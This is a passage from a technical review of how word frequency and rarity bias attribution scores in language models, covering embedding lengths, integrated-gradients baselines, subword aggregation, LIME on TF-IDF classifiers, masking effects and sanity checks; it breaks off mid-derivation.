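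Punctuation and BERT's special tokens, such as the one that separates two passages, distort these figures because they are very common and receive very large attention weights but have short transformed vectors. Without special tokens, periods and commas, the correlation was 0.69 for vector length and 0.28 for attention weights. BERT therefore limits the influence of common words mainly by shortening their vectors. Attention weights alone miss most of this effect, while a score that multiplies the weight by the vector's length includes it. Including it is correct for a single layer, because the length is part of what the layer computes, but the score doesn't show whether the final output depends on the word.

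A Transformer layer also adds each position's previous vector to the result of attention (the residual connection) and, in BERT, then rescales the sum to a standard size (layer normalization). Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, included both steps and calculated the relative contribution of the other tokens to each new vector:

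$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \text{part from other tokens} \rVert}{\lVert \text{part from other tokens} \rVert + \lVert \text{part from token } i \rVert}$$

In the standard-sized BERT, this ratio averaged 19%, far below the 50% that earlier work had assumed. It was also lower for rarer words, with a correlation of −0.54 between frequency rank and the ratio, or −0.84 when the team left out layer normalization. Context therefore changes a rare word's position less than a common word's, so more of the original word remains there. A method that assumes the same ratio for every token will underestimate how much of a rare word remains at its position.

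The pattern was stronger in a larger BERT but disappeared or reversed in four smaller ones. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough capacity to learn it. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) broadly supports the pattern with a study of ten models, including decoders with up to 32 billion parameters. The study put each of 800 words into the same 128 sentence templates and compared the word's internal representations across the sentences. These representations changed more with context for words that had little effect on a model's answers, which tended to be common or unspecific words.

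### Whether rare words have longer vectors

An embedding's length directly affects gradient × input, and it affects integrated gradients when the baseline is zero. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier research for the claim that frequent tokens have shorter embeddings than rare ones. This is true of some embeddings, but the relation can be absent or reversed, depending on how they were trained.

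The claim fits skip-gram, a method from 2013 for learning word embeddings, better known through the software word2vec. Skip-gram learns to distinguish a word's real neighbours from random words, and common words appear more often among the random ones. If training is perfect, the probability of a neighbour $w'$ near a word $w$ is

$$p(w' \mid w) = \nu\, q(w')\, e^{u_w \cdot v_{w'}}$$

where $u_w$ and $v_{w'}$ are the two words' vectors, $\nu$ is the number of random words per real neighbour, and $q$ is the distribution that supplies the random words. Since $q$ already accounts for how common $w'$ is, the vectors only need to encode how much the presence of $w$ changes the probability. "The" can appear next to almost anything and changes little, so it has a short vector.

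Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, made this precise. They measured a word's information gain, which is how far the distribution of its neighbours departs from the overall distribution of words:

$$\mathrm{KL}(w) = \sum_{w'} p(w' \mid w) \log \frac{p(w' \mid w)}{p(w')}$$

In a corpus of 17 million words, the information gain was 0.04 for "the" and 10.24 for "stenella", a genus of dolphins. Among words that occurred more than 1,000 times, the squared length of a word's vector closely followed its information gain, with an $R^2$ of 0.83.

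Part of a rare word's high information gain is sampling error, though. If we count five neighbours on each side, a word that occurs ten times has only 100 neighbours, and their distribution will differ from that of the whole corpus by chance alone. When Oyama and colleagues shuffled the corpus so that no word carried any information about its neighbours, rare words still had a high information gain.

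The team then corrected the vector lengths by comparing words of similar frequency. A randomly chosen proper noun had a longer vector than a randomly chosen verb about 66% of the time before the correction and 84% after it. Vector length in skip-gram therefore reflects both how informative a word is and how rare it is, and a score that multiplies by length will reflect both.

Most language models learn differently. They predict a token with a softmax, which turns the dot products between a context vector and every token's output embedding into probabilities. Nothing else supplies the base frequency, so the dot products have to account for the fact that "the" is common. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, explain that the relation between length and frequency is then reversed. Under a simple theoretical model of this kind, a word's vector $w$ with $d$ dimensions satisfies

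$$\lVert w \rVert^2 \approx 2d \log p(w) + \text{constant}$$

so more frequent words have longer vectors.

This result concerns output embeddings, whereas attribution uses input embeddings. Some models use the same embeddings for input and output, which is called weight tying. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B after 10,000 training steps. In the tied version, embedding length rose with token frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text, then fell for the most common tokens. The untied version's output embeddings followed the same pattern, but its input embeddings had barely changed since the start of training, and nearly all had lengths between 0.8 and 1.0. At that stage, multiplying by the length of an input embedding would have added little frequency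 information to the untied model's attribution scores.

Longer training can make the rarest tokens' vectors extremely short. Weight decay, a standard training technique, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. As *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes, earlier research found that it affects low-frequency tokens disproportionately. The extreme case is a token that never appears in the training text. In an untied model, nothing counteracts the decay of its input embedding $e_v$, so after $T$ steps its length is

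$$\lVert e_v^{(T)} \rVert = \lVert e_v^{(0)} \rVert \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - \eta_t \lambda)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, checked 291 open models for tokens that ordinary text could trigger and whose input embeddings were shorter than one millionth. They found such tokens in 67 of the 190 untied models and in none of the 101 tied ones. In OLMoE-1B-7B, nearly all of these tokens had embeddings with a length of about $3 \times 10^{-12}$, and none of these tokens occurred in a 364-million-token sample of the training data. Every token that did occur had an embedding length between 0.11 and 0.60.

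These differences weaken the argument by Sundararajan and colleagues that an all-zero baseline suits text because unimportant words have short vectors. The argument fits skip-gram, but in a tied model some of the longest vectors may belong to fairly common words, and in an untied model the shortest may belong to tokens the model never learned. Other models give rare tokens larger embeddings. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* reports a correlation of −0.63 between a token's count and the variance of its embedding's values. An auditor can check a particular open model by plotting embedding length against token frequency, without running the model.

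### The distance from the baseline

A small linear model shows how the choice of baseline turns a difference in length into a difference in attribution. Suppose each embedding is a single number, 1 for a frequent word and 2 for a rare one, and the model multiplies each by 0.3 and adds the results. For a text that contains both words, the output is 0.9. The gradient is 0.3 for both words, so integrated gradients is simply 0.3 times the distance from the baseline:

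| Baseline | Frequent word | Rare word | Sum of scores | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero embedding) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0 |
| 1.5 (average, each word counted once) | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.90 − 0.90 |
| 1.1 (average, weighted by frequency) | −0.03 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.90 − 0.66 |

With a zero baseline, the rare word gets twice the score of the frequent one. With the average, 1.5, as the baseline, the two scores have the same size and opposite signs. Both results satisfy completeness, but the first measures how the output changes when the words replace zero vectors, and the second when they replace average vectors. If the rare word had the shorter vector, the zero baseline would give the frequent word the higher score.

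The last row assumes that the frequent word occurs nine times as often as the rare one, so the average is close to the frequent word's embedding and that word gets almost no credit. In practice, "average embedding" can mean either this frequency-weighted mean or a mean that counts each token once. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), for example, lists the unweighted mean of all of RoBERTa's input embeddings as one option. Most entries in a vocabulary are rare, so this mean mostly reflects rare tokens. Yokoi and colleagues point out that word vectors cluster by frequency, and that the frequency-weighted mean lies near the cluster of common words.

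*Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (Li, 2022) found a similar pattern in the lower layers of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Frequent tokens were close to the centre of the distribution and rare ones at the edge, though the effect faded in higher layers. Li located the centre using running text, in which common words supply most of the data, so the pattern partly results from that weighting. Rare words would likewise be further, on average, from a baseline computed from running text.

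The two words' scores differ by 0.3 in every row of the table, which is also how much the output falls if we replace the rare word with the frequent one. In a linear model, the difference between two words' scores does not depend on the baseline, provided both words have the same baseline and slope. The baseline does affect the sign of each score, the ratio between them and any ranking by absolute size. Language models are not linear, so even the difference may change, but comparing specific words is still safer than treating one word's score as its importance.

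Researchers have looked for a baseline that treats all words alike. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues against the padding token, which fills up short texts, because its untrained embedding may happen to be closer to some words than to others. BERT-style models learn to fill in a mask token that can stand for any word, so its embedding should ideally be equally close to all of them. An auditor can check this by comparing the mask embedding's distances to common and rare words.

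*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also favors the mask token, because the model's output at the baseline should be near zero. For a text of 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 with mask tokens and 1.12 with padding tokens. For a single token, the outputs were almost the same, at 1.36 and 1.40. A near-zero baseline output makes the scores easier to interpret, since they then add up to roughly the model's whole output for the text, but it does not guarantee that common and rare words are equally far from the baseline.

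Most current language models are trained without a mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask embedding as the baseline for a model trained with it, and notes that models that predict text from left to right have no equivalent. They have not learned to treat zero embeddings or padding as missing information. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) called the choice of a better baseline an open issue, after integrated gradients with a zero baseline produced no recognizable pattern. For these models, an auditor could use several baseline words that are similar in frequency to the word under study. In the example above, using another rare word with an embedding of 2 as the baseline would give the rare word a score of 0, because the model treats the two identically.

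### The size of the gradient

The gradient may itself depend on frequency. In *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024) trained a small LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time, to classify the sentiment of Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. They added up each input token's gradients, recorded after each of ten passes through the data, and found that the total was smaller for more frequent tokens.

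This is weak evidence about attribution scores, partly because these were gradients of the training loss, which depend on how wrong the model is. In a classifier of this type, the loss gradient is the gradient of the model's raw score multiplied by the difference between the predicted probability and the correct label. If the model gives 99% to the correct label, the loss gradient is only a hundredth as large as the score's gradient, however much the score depends on the word.

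Gradients can also cancel out when added up. The paper defines a token's total as

$$\phi(E_i) = \Bigl\lVert \sum_{t} \sum_{j} \nabla E_{i,j}^{t} \Bigr\rVert$$

where the sums run over passes through the data and occurrences of the token. A common word that appears in both positive and negative reviews may have a gradient of +1 in one and −1 in the other. Its total is then 0, even though the gradient had a size of 1 each time. Java and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, but it assumes that the size of the gradient is proportional to the token's information content, which is the relation in question.

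The studies of BERT and human readers provide more direct evidence, because they measured gradients of the output in a trained model and found higher scores for rarer words. But they also summed the scores of each word's pieces, so part of the correlation may come from the summing rather than from the gradients of individual tokens.

Embedding length can influence gradients too. If a model rescales every embedding to length 1 before using it, doubling an embedding's length leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient, because a step of a given size now changes the embedding's direction only half as much. Words with short vectors therefore get higher gradient norms, even though length doesn't affect the output. Gradient × input would be zero for every word, since moving along the embedding changes only its length. Real models are less extreme, because the residual connection usually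 preserves some information about length.

The near-zero embeddings that Liu and colleagues found can make this effect very large. This happens mainly in gated models such as Mamba, which carry forward a running summary of the text instead of attending to each earlier token. In Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, which combines Mamba and attention layers, the largest entry in a token's gradient was about 0.18 divided by the embedding's length, for lengths from 1 down to $10^{-30}$. For an embedding of length $10^{-12}$, that entry would be about $2 \times 10^{11}$. In Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary Transformer, the gradient stayed between 56 and 98 for a token in the middle of a text.

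The researchers were studying training failures and measured the gradient of the training loss, but the gradient of a predicted token's log probability should behave similarly. The gradient-norm score for one of these tokens would be far higher than for any other word in the text, although the model had learned nothing about the token. This would be a clear frequency artifact, and it could affect real audits because the tokens include pieces of Telugu and Basque words in Nemotron models and Mongolian words in Falcon-H1. Gradient × input should largely avoid the problem, since multiplying by the tiny embedding cancels most of the increase.

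### Adding up the pieces of a word

Tokenizers usually keep common words whole and split rare ones into pieces, so a score for a rare word often has to combine several token scores. Suppose a rare word consists of three pieces with scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a common word is a single token with a score of 0.25:

| Method | Rare word | Common word |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.25 |
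| Maximum | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The rare word scores more than twice as high as the common word if we add up the scores of its subword pieces, lower if we average them, and slightly higher if we take the maximum.

Summing the scores of a word's pieces is the natural choice for methods whose scores add up to the change in the output. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) sums SHAP values for this reason. In the example, summing keeps the two words' total at 0.85, while averaging lowers it to 0.45. In a linear model, the sum equals the change in the output when the baseline replaces the whole word, so a high total for a long word can be correct.

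The case for summing is weaker for gradient norms, which are never negative. Even an irrelevant token usually gets a small positive score. If that score is 0.05, an irrelevant word of four pieces gets 0.20, four times as much as an irrelevant word of one piece. Averaging removes this advantage, but it can hide a piece that matters. A word whose pieces score 0.6, 0 and 0 has the same average as one whose three pieces each score 0.2.

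Scores can concentrate on one piece of a word. *DePass* (2025), which traces how much each token contributes to an output, found that scores may spread across a word's pieces, and that a high score on one piece can indicate that it triggers the model's memory of the full word. Taking the maximum over the pieces preserves that high score. But the maximum also tends to be higher for words with many pieces, because the largest of several noisy scores tends to be higher than a single noisy score. It can also mislead when scores can be negative. For example, two pieces with scores of 0.4 and −0.3 have a maximum of 0.4, although together they contribute only 0.1.

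Taking the maximum of token scores instead of their sum does not always change the result. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) combined token scores into scores for whole examples in a prompt and found the same overall trend with both methods. This may not carry over to words. Summing gives no example much of an advantage if the examples have similar lengths, but one word in a sentence may have five times as many pieces as the next.

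Cho and colleagues tested whether rare words seem to have more influence because they are split into more pieces. They put their 800 words into 150 questions, such as one about the word's gender, and measured how far each word moved the model's answer from the average answer. Rarer or more specific words, such as the names of famous people, moved it further. This held even among words with the same number of pieces, so the number of pieces doesn't fully explain the influence of rare words. Since the test measured changes in the output and not attribution scores, it suggests that some of the correlation between scores and rarity reflects real reliance.

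Summing a word's scores across a corpus introduces frequency again, this time in favour of common words. If "the" averages 0.01 over 10,000 occurrences and "masterpiece" averages 0.8 over five, their totals are 100 and 4. A list of a model's most important words can therefore change greatly depending on whether it uses totals or averages. *TopEx* (2023), a method for comparing models, sums each word's absolute Shapley values but includes a weighting that can remove the effect of word frequency.

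An analyst can avoid combining the scores of separate pieces by changing the whole word at once. In an experiment with spoken commands, *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that altering word-length segments of the input gave much more reliable scores than altering small parts and combining the results. For text, the equivalent is to remove or mask all of a word's pieces together, so that each word gets one score however many pieces it has.

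## How removing words and fitting surrogate models brings rarity into a score

Methods that remove or replace words use only the model's output, so their calculations don't involve embedding lengths or gradients. Rarity can still affect the scores, because a model's inputs may already depend on it or because rare words are harder to guess from the rest of the text. The model's output may also change because removing a word damages the text.

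### How LIME scores a text

LIME's linear model is called a surrogate, and its coefficients are the attribution scores. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out what these coefficients are for simple classifiers. With the default settings, LIME takes these steps:

1. It lists the $d$ distinct words of the text.
2. It draws a number $s$ between 1 and $d$ at random, picks $s$ of the distinct words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. It repeats this to make about 5,000 shortened copies.
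3. It runs the model on each copy and records the output.
4. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original. The distance is $1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d}$, which depends only on the share of words deleted. A copy that has lost a tenth of its words has a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half has 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths has 0.02.
5. It fits a weighted linear regression that predicts the output from which words remain.

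None of these steps uses a word's frequency in a corpus. LIME deletes a rare word as often as a common one, and deleting either adds the same amount to the distance. But repetition within the text may raise the scores of common words. If "the" occurs eight times in a review, LIME deletes all eight together and gives them a single score.

For a long text, and if all copies have equal weight, the coefficient of word $j$ is approximately

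$$\beta_j \approx 3\left(\mathbb{E}[f \mid j \text{ remains}] - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k} \mathbb{E}[f \mid k \text{ remains}]\right)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average output over the copies in question. A word scores high if the output is higher when that word remains than when a typical word remains.

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if the word "food" is present and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 1 over the copies that contain "food". Over the copies that contain another word, such as "about", the average is ⅔, because those copies have lost a third of their other words on average. "Food" therefore gets a score of 3 × (1 − ⅔) = 1, and every other word gets 0. These scores would be the same whether "food" occurred in one document of the training corpus or in all of them, so LIME adds no rarity effect of its own when a model uses only the presence of a word.

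### Models that read TF-IDF values

Many older classifiers turn a text into a list of TF-IDF values, one for each word in the vocabulary. Mardaoui and Garreau use a common version of the formula:

$$\phi_j = \frac{m_j v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k m_k^2 v_k^2}}, \qquad v_j = \ln\frac{N+1}{N_j+1} + 1$$

Here $m_j$ is the number of times word $j$ occurs in the text, $N$ is the number of documents in the corpus, and $N_j$ is the number that contain the word. The denominator rescales the list so that it always has length 1 as a vector. A linear model then multiplies each value by a learned weight $\lambda_j$ and adds up the results. For such a model, Mardaoui and Garreau proved that

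$$\beta_j \approx 1.36\, \lambda_j\, \phi_j$$

A word's LIME score is thus proportional to its weight in the model and to its TF-IDF value.

Take a corpus of 999 documents and a text that contains two words once each. One of the words appears in 499 documents and the other in 9. Their IDF factors are

$$\ln\frac{1000}{500} + 1 \approx 1.69 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln\frac{1000}{10} + 1 \approx 5.61$$

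Suppose the model gives both words a weight of 1 and all other words a weight of 0, and that the text's list of TF-IDF values has a length of 20 before rescaling:

| | Word in 499 documents | Word in 9 documents |
|---|---|---|
| IDF factor | 1.69 | 5.61 |
| TF-IDF value | 0.085 | 0.280 |
| LIME score | 0.115 | 0.381 |
| Drop in output when deleted | 0.084 | 0.277 |

The rarer word scores 3.3 times as high, even though the two words have equal weights. The difference is faithful to the model, because the model's input for the rarer word is 3.3 times as large. The last row confirms this without LIME, since deleting only the rarer word lowers the output 3.3 times as much as deleting only the more common one.

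When two words have equal weights, the rarer one has more influence on the model's output, because a weight is the effect of one unit of TF-IDF and the rarer word has more units. This extra influence comes from the choice of TF-IDF inputs, so an auditor who thinks it excessive should object to the model rather than to the explanation.

The constant 1.36 comes from the rescaling. When LIME deletes words, the TF-IDF values of the remaining words grow so that the list keeps its length of 1. Copies that keep a given word have lost about a third of the rest, so its value is larger by a factor of about $1/\sqrt{2/3} \approx 1.22$. Copies that keep two given words have lost about a quarter of the rest, which gives $1/\sqrt{3/4} \approx 1.15$. The constant is 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15 = 1.36. Without rescaling, both factors would be 1, and the score would equal the weight times the TF-IDF value. The constant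 is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect comparisons between words in the same text.

The formula is an approximation that assumes many copies, all weighted equally, and no single word that dominates the text's TF-IDF values. Mardaoui and Garreau tested it on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, using linear models with random weights. For a review with 29 distinct words, 100 runs of LIME with default settings agreed closely with the formula, even though those settings weight the copies unequally.

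The formula matched LIME's scores less well, overestimating their size, when LIME gave much more weight to the copies closest to the original. In another experiment, changing how strongly LIME favors close copies turned the score of the word "came" from negative to positive. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose this setting, so an auditor should check that a ranking stays the same at other values.

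### Whether TF-IDF is part of LIME

The TF-IDF calculation belongs to the model being explained, although Mardaoui and Garreau present it as LIME's first step. If it were part of LIME, LIME might bring rarity into the scores of any model. According to LIME's documentation, the user supplies a function that takes a list of strings and returns probabilities. LIME's text code deletes words and passes the shortened strings to that function without calculating TF-IDF values itself, so anyone explaining a TF-IDF classifier has to include the calculation in the function. The theorem still holds, because it concerns the combined output of the calculation and the classifier.

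A transformer receives tokens but no document frequencies, so the 1.36 formula doesn't apply to it. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) derives LIME scores for a simple token-based classifier with one attention layer. The resulting formula depends on the model's parameters and the text, so corpus frequency can influence the scores only through what the model learned in training.

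If LIME gives rare words high scores in a transformer, the cause must be how the transformer's output changed when words were removed. The model may rely on those words, or the gaps left in the text may have changed its output. Multiplying or dividing the scores by IDF would not correct them, because they were not computed with an IDF factor.

LIME also has a setting for models that use word order. It scores each occurrence of a word separately and replaces the word with the string "UNKWORDZ" instead of deleting it. Scoring occurrences separately solves the problem of repeated words, but ordinary text doesn't contain "UNKWORDZ", and a tokenizer will probably split it into several pieces. The model may react to the replacement as well as to the loss of the word.

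### Averaging a token out

Some methods leave a token's position in place and average over the tokens that could have filled it. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, proposed such a score in May 2026. Let $x_i$ be a token in the prompt, $c$ the rest of the prompt, on both sides of the token, and $r$ the model's response. The score is

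$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid x_i, c)}{P(r \mid c)}, \qquad P(r \mid c) = \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid c)\, P(r \mid x', c)$$

The numerator is the probability of the response given the actual prompt. The denominator is the response's average probability with each vocabulary token $x'$ in this position, weighted by $P(x' \mid c)$, the probability the model assigns to that token there. A decoder predicts only from left to right, so Shilpika and colleagues calculate $P(x' \mid c)$ from the probability of $x'$ after the preceding tokens and the probability of the following tokens if $x'$ is there, both of which a decoder can compute.

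Bayes' rule connects this score to surprisal. It gives

$$\frac{P(r \mid x_i, c)}{P(r \mid c)} = \frac{P(x_i \mid c, r)}{P(x_i \mid c)}$$

and taking logarithms turns the score into a difference between two surprisals:

$$A_i = \underbrace{-\log P(x_i \mid c)}_{\text{surprisal given the prompt}} - \underbrace{\big(-\log P(x_i \mid c, r)\big)}_{\text{surprisal given prompt and response}}$$

The score is the token's surprisal given the rest of the prompt, minus its surprisal once the response is also known. Surprisal can't be negative, so

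$$A_i \le -\log P(x_i \mid c)$$

With logarithms to base 2, a token with a probability of 1/2 can score at most 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1024 at most 10 bits. This is because the denominator is an average that includes the token itself. A token with a probability of 1/2 has half the weight in that average, so the response can be at most twice as likely with this token as it is on average.

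Suppose someone asks a model "What is the capital of France?" and it answers "Paris". Given only the rest of the question, "France" has a probability of 1/64. Adding the answer makes it almost certain, so "France" scores 6 bits. If the question is about Tuvalu and the answer is "Funafuti", the country's name starts with a probability of 1/4096 and scores 12 bits. The rarer name scores twice as high, even though both answers depend completely on the country.

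The scores are correct as measures of how much each token raised the probability of the response. Without the name of the country, "Paris" would still have been a reasonable guess, while "Funafuti" would have been very unlikely. But it would be wrong to conclude that the model relied on "Tuvalu" twice as much as on "France". An auditor can avoid this mistake by reporting the ceiling next to each score, which shows that both names reach the maximum, 6 out of 6 bits for "France" and 12 out of 12 for "Tuvalu".

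A rare token can also score zero if the response gives no information about it, because its surprisal then stays the same. For example, the name of the person who asks about France may have a surprisal of 15 bits, but the answer "Paris" gives no information about the name. A score is negative when the response makes the token less likely, and the ceiling doesn't limit how negative it can be.

The score also can't exceed $-\log P(r \mid c)$, the surprisal of the response without the token, because $P(r \mid x_i, c)$ can't exceed 1. In the earlier question about Charles Oakley, if a model gave the yes/no label a probability of 1/4 without knowing the name, "Charles" could score at most 2 bits, however rare it was. Scores should therefore follow token surprisal more closely for long or unusual responses than for a choice between a few labels.

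The ceiling depends on surprisal in context, not on corpus frequency, so an auditor who controls only for frequency will miss part of the built-in correlation.

Shilpika and colleagues tested their score with seven prompts on eight models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. For each position, they also calculated the entropy, the average surprisal of the tokens that could appear there. Near-zero scores mostly occurred where entropy was low, and strongly positive or negative ones where it was high. The ceiling explains much of this pattern, because a nearly certain token can't have a high positive score.

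GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the two oldest models, had more tokens with high entropy and a score near zero than the other models. These tokens were hard to predict from the rest of the prompt, yet had almost no effect on the response. Shilpika and colleagues take this as a sign of incomplete training, though seven prompts are not much evidence. Either way, a token can be hard to predict and still get a low score.

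Splitting a word into pieces lowers this kind of score. In one prompt, the models split "Passage" into two tokens but kept "Question" whole, and "Passage" scored lower. GPT-Neo also split "Sentence" and gave it a lower score than models that kept it whole. The ceiling may explain this, because each piece makes the other easier to guess. If a rare word has a surprisal of 12 bits, but either of its two pieces has a probability of 1/2 once the other is known, each piece can score at most 1 bit and their sum can't exceed 2. Averaging out the whole word at once would restore the ceiling of 12. This bias lowers the scores of rare words, whereas adding up gradient norms favours them.

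Saving computing time could cause another problem. The full average requires the model to evaluate the response with every token in the vocabulary at each position in the prompt, so Shilpika and colleagues suggest including only the most probable tokens. If the actual token is too rare to be among them, it no longer contributes to the average and the ceiling disappears. A rare token could then get a very high score just because it was left out. Always including the actual token, with its original probability, would prevent this.

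### How models react to deleted words

A text with a word deleted or blanked out is often unlike the training data (out-of-distribution), and the model may react to that. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, give an example from a sentiment classifier, which gave "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 97.9% probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered the probability to 89.0%, while replacing it with the word "a" lowered it only to 97.7%. Blanking out the comma therefore lowered the probability by almost nine percentage points, even though the comma itself hardly mattered.

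Kim and colleagues point out that neural networks tend to be less confident about out-of-distribution inputs, which inflates the scores of unimportant tokens. In their examples, punctuation marks and "to" were among the tokens that wrongly scored high. These tokens are very common, so the effect can weaken a correlation between scores and rarity as well as strengthen it. Deleting a preposition may damage a sentence's grammar more than deleting a rare adjective.

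The effect also depends on the model. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020) notes that deleting random words suits models that treat a text as an unordered collection of words. A TF-IDF classifier treats a text with missing words as a shorter text, but BERT uses the relations between words, and random deletion can separate a verb from its subject. The theorem about LIME and TF-IDF therefore covers the kind of model that deletion disrupts least.

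The number of deleted words also matters. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found in *Double Trouble* that deleting a single word barely reduced the accuracy of BERT classifiers. LIME deletes about half of the words in an average copy of the input, often leaving ungrammatical fragments. When the team had BERT fill the gaps with the most likely words, LIME's scores consistently did better in tests that retrained the classifier without the highest-scoring words, but they agreed no better with the words that people had marked as important.

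### Replacing words with plausible alternatives

Kim and colleagues' main proposed remedy, input marginalization, is to average over plausible replacements, as in the score for prompt tokens. BERT suggests words for the gap, the classifier processes the text with each suggestion, and BERT's probabilities serve as the weights. On movie reviews, emotionally neutral words scored 0.175 on average when the researchers blanked words out and 0.053 when they averaged over replacements.

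Only part of this improvement need come from avoiding strange text. Many neutral words are easy to guess, and averaging gives such words low scores anyway. If the classifier's output is $f(x)$ and BERT gives the actual word a probability of $p$, the drop in output can be at most

$$f(x) - \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid c)\, f(x', c) \le 1 - p$$

because the actual word makes up a share $p$ of the average and contributes nothing to the drop.

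Pham and colleagues consider this a serious flaw. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 99.97%, so the drop is at most 0.0003, however much the classifier relies on the word. Kim and colleagues measure the change in log odds, which can magnify small drops when a classifier is nearly certain. But "hot" still scored close to zero, even after Pham and colleagues randomized the classifier's last layer.

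Suppose a classifier's output is 0.99 with "hot" and 0.10 with any other word in its place. Replacing the word lowers the output by 0.89, so under the causal definition the classifier relies heavily on "hot". But the averaged score is only 0.0003 × 0.89, or about 0.0003, because the word adds almost no information to the rest of the sentence. A low averaged score is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores a word, especially a predictable one.

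The score also depends on the model that supplies the replacements. Kim and colleagues first used a general-purpose BERT and then one they had trained further on movie reviews. In one example, the switch reduced the score of "film" from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. The sentiment classifier was the same both times, so the change came from the replacement model, which had presumably learned how common these words are in movie reviews. Auditors comparing scores from different studies should check which replacement model each study used.

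Replacing a rare word with a likely alternative usually also makes the text more ordinary, because language models tend to predict common words. Using a replacement of similar frequency, as in the earlier test for "charles", avoids this confound.

There is no clear evidence that averaging beats deletion for single words. Pham and colleagues found that averaging did better than deletion when the test of the scores also replaced words with BERT's suggestions, and worse when the test deleted them. In their other tests, averaging did no better than deletion. Their results suggest that replacement is more useful for LIME, which removes many words from each copy, than for methods that remove one word at a time.

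### Other replies to the problem

Another remedy is to train the model on texts with missing words. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) adds a copy of each training text with most of its tokens removed at random and its label unchanged. Models trained this way are much more robust to missing words, so a drop in their output is less likely to be caused by the text being unusual. But this training produces a different model. Someone auditing a model already in use would learn about the retrained version, which may rely on different words.

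Researchers still use masking to score tokens in newer models. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for decoders that combines three measures, one of which is the information lost when a token is masked. Most decoders never saw a mask token in training, so the same concern applies to that part of the score.

A drop in probability after deleting a word is still a real effect on the model's output, even if the gap left by the word causes part of it. In Kim and colleagues' example, blanking out a comma lowered the probability by 8.9 percentage points. If blanking out a rare name in the same sentence lowered it by 10 points, most of that drop could be due to the gap. An auditor could estimate this share by blanking out several words that should not matter, preferably ones with a grammatical role similar to the name's, and comparing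 the drops.

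## What scores show when the model has learned nothing

An attribution method that favours rare words regardless of the model should also favour them in a model with random weights, or in one trained on meaningless labels. Researchers first ran such tests on image classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some saliency maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that highlights sharp changes in brightness. When they replaced a classifier's weights with random ones, some of these maps hardly changed.

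An edge detector uses no model and no training data, so its output can't explain a model's decision. But the outline it draws of a bird looks like a good reason to label the picture "bird", and people may mistake it for an explanation.

The counterpart for text would be a map of word rarity, which colours each word by its IDF without using a model. In the question about Charles Oakley, "oakley" would probably get one of the strongest colours and "did" one of the weakest.

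The analogy is limited because edges are part of the image, whereas a word's rarity depends on a corpus. A pretrained model has learned from a corpus, so randomizing its weights can erase its information about word frequency, while the edges in a picture remain.

### Randomizing weights and labels

The weight-randomization test compares a trained model's attribution scores with those from a copy with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues randomized the layers cumulatively, from output to input, and also one at a time. Plain gradients passed because their scores changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its scores stayed almost the same.

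The outline of a bird remained visible in gradient × input and integrated gradients scores after the researchers had randomized many layers, and the absolute scores still correlated with the originals. But the correlation between signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the researchers randomized the top layers.

The label-randomization test shuffles the labels in the training data and trains a new model on them. In the same study, the new models memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Plain gradients changed again, while integrated gradients and gradient × input still showed the shape of the object. If scores stay the same after the labels are shuffled, they can't explain what the model learned about how inputs relate to labels.

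Multiplying by the input preserves the shape because the input is the same in both models. For text, the same multiplication could preserve differences in embedding length. Suppose the gradient $g$ at a word consists of independent random numbers with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If they follow a normal distribution, the word's gradient × input score does too, and its average absolute size is

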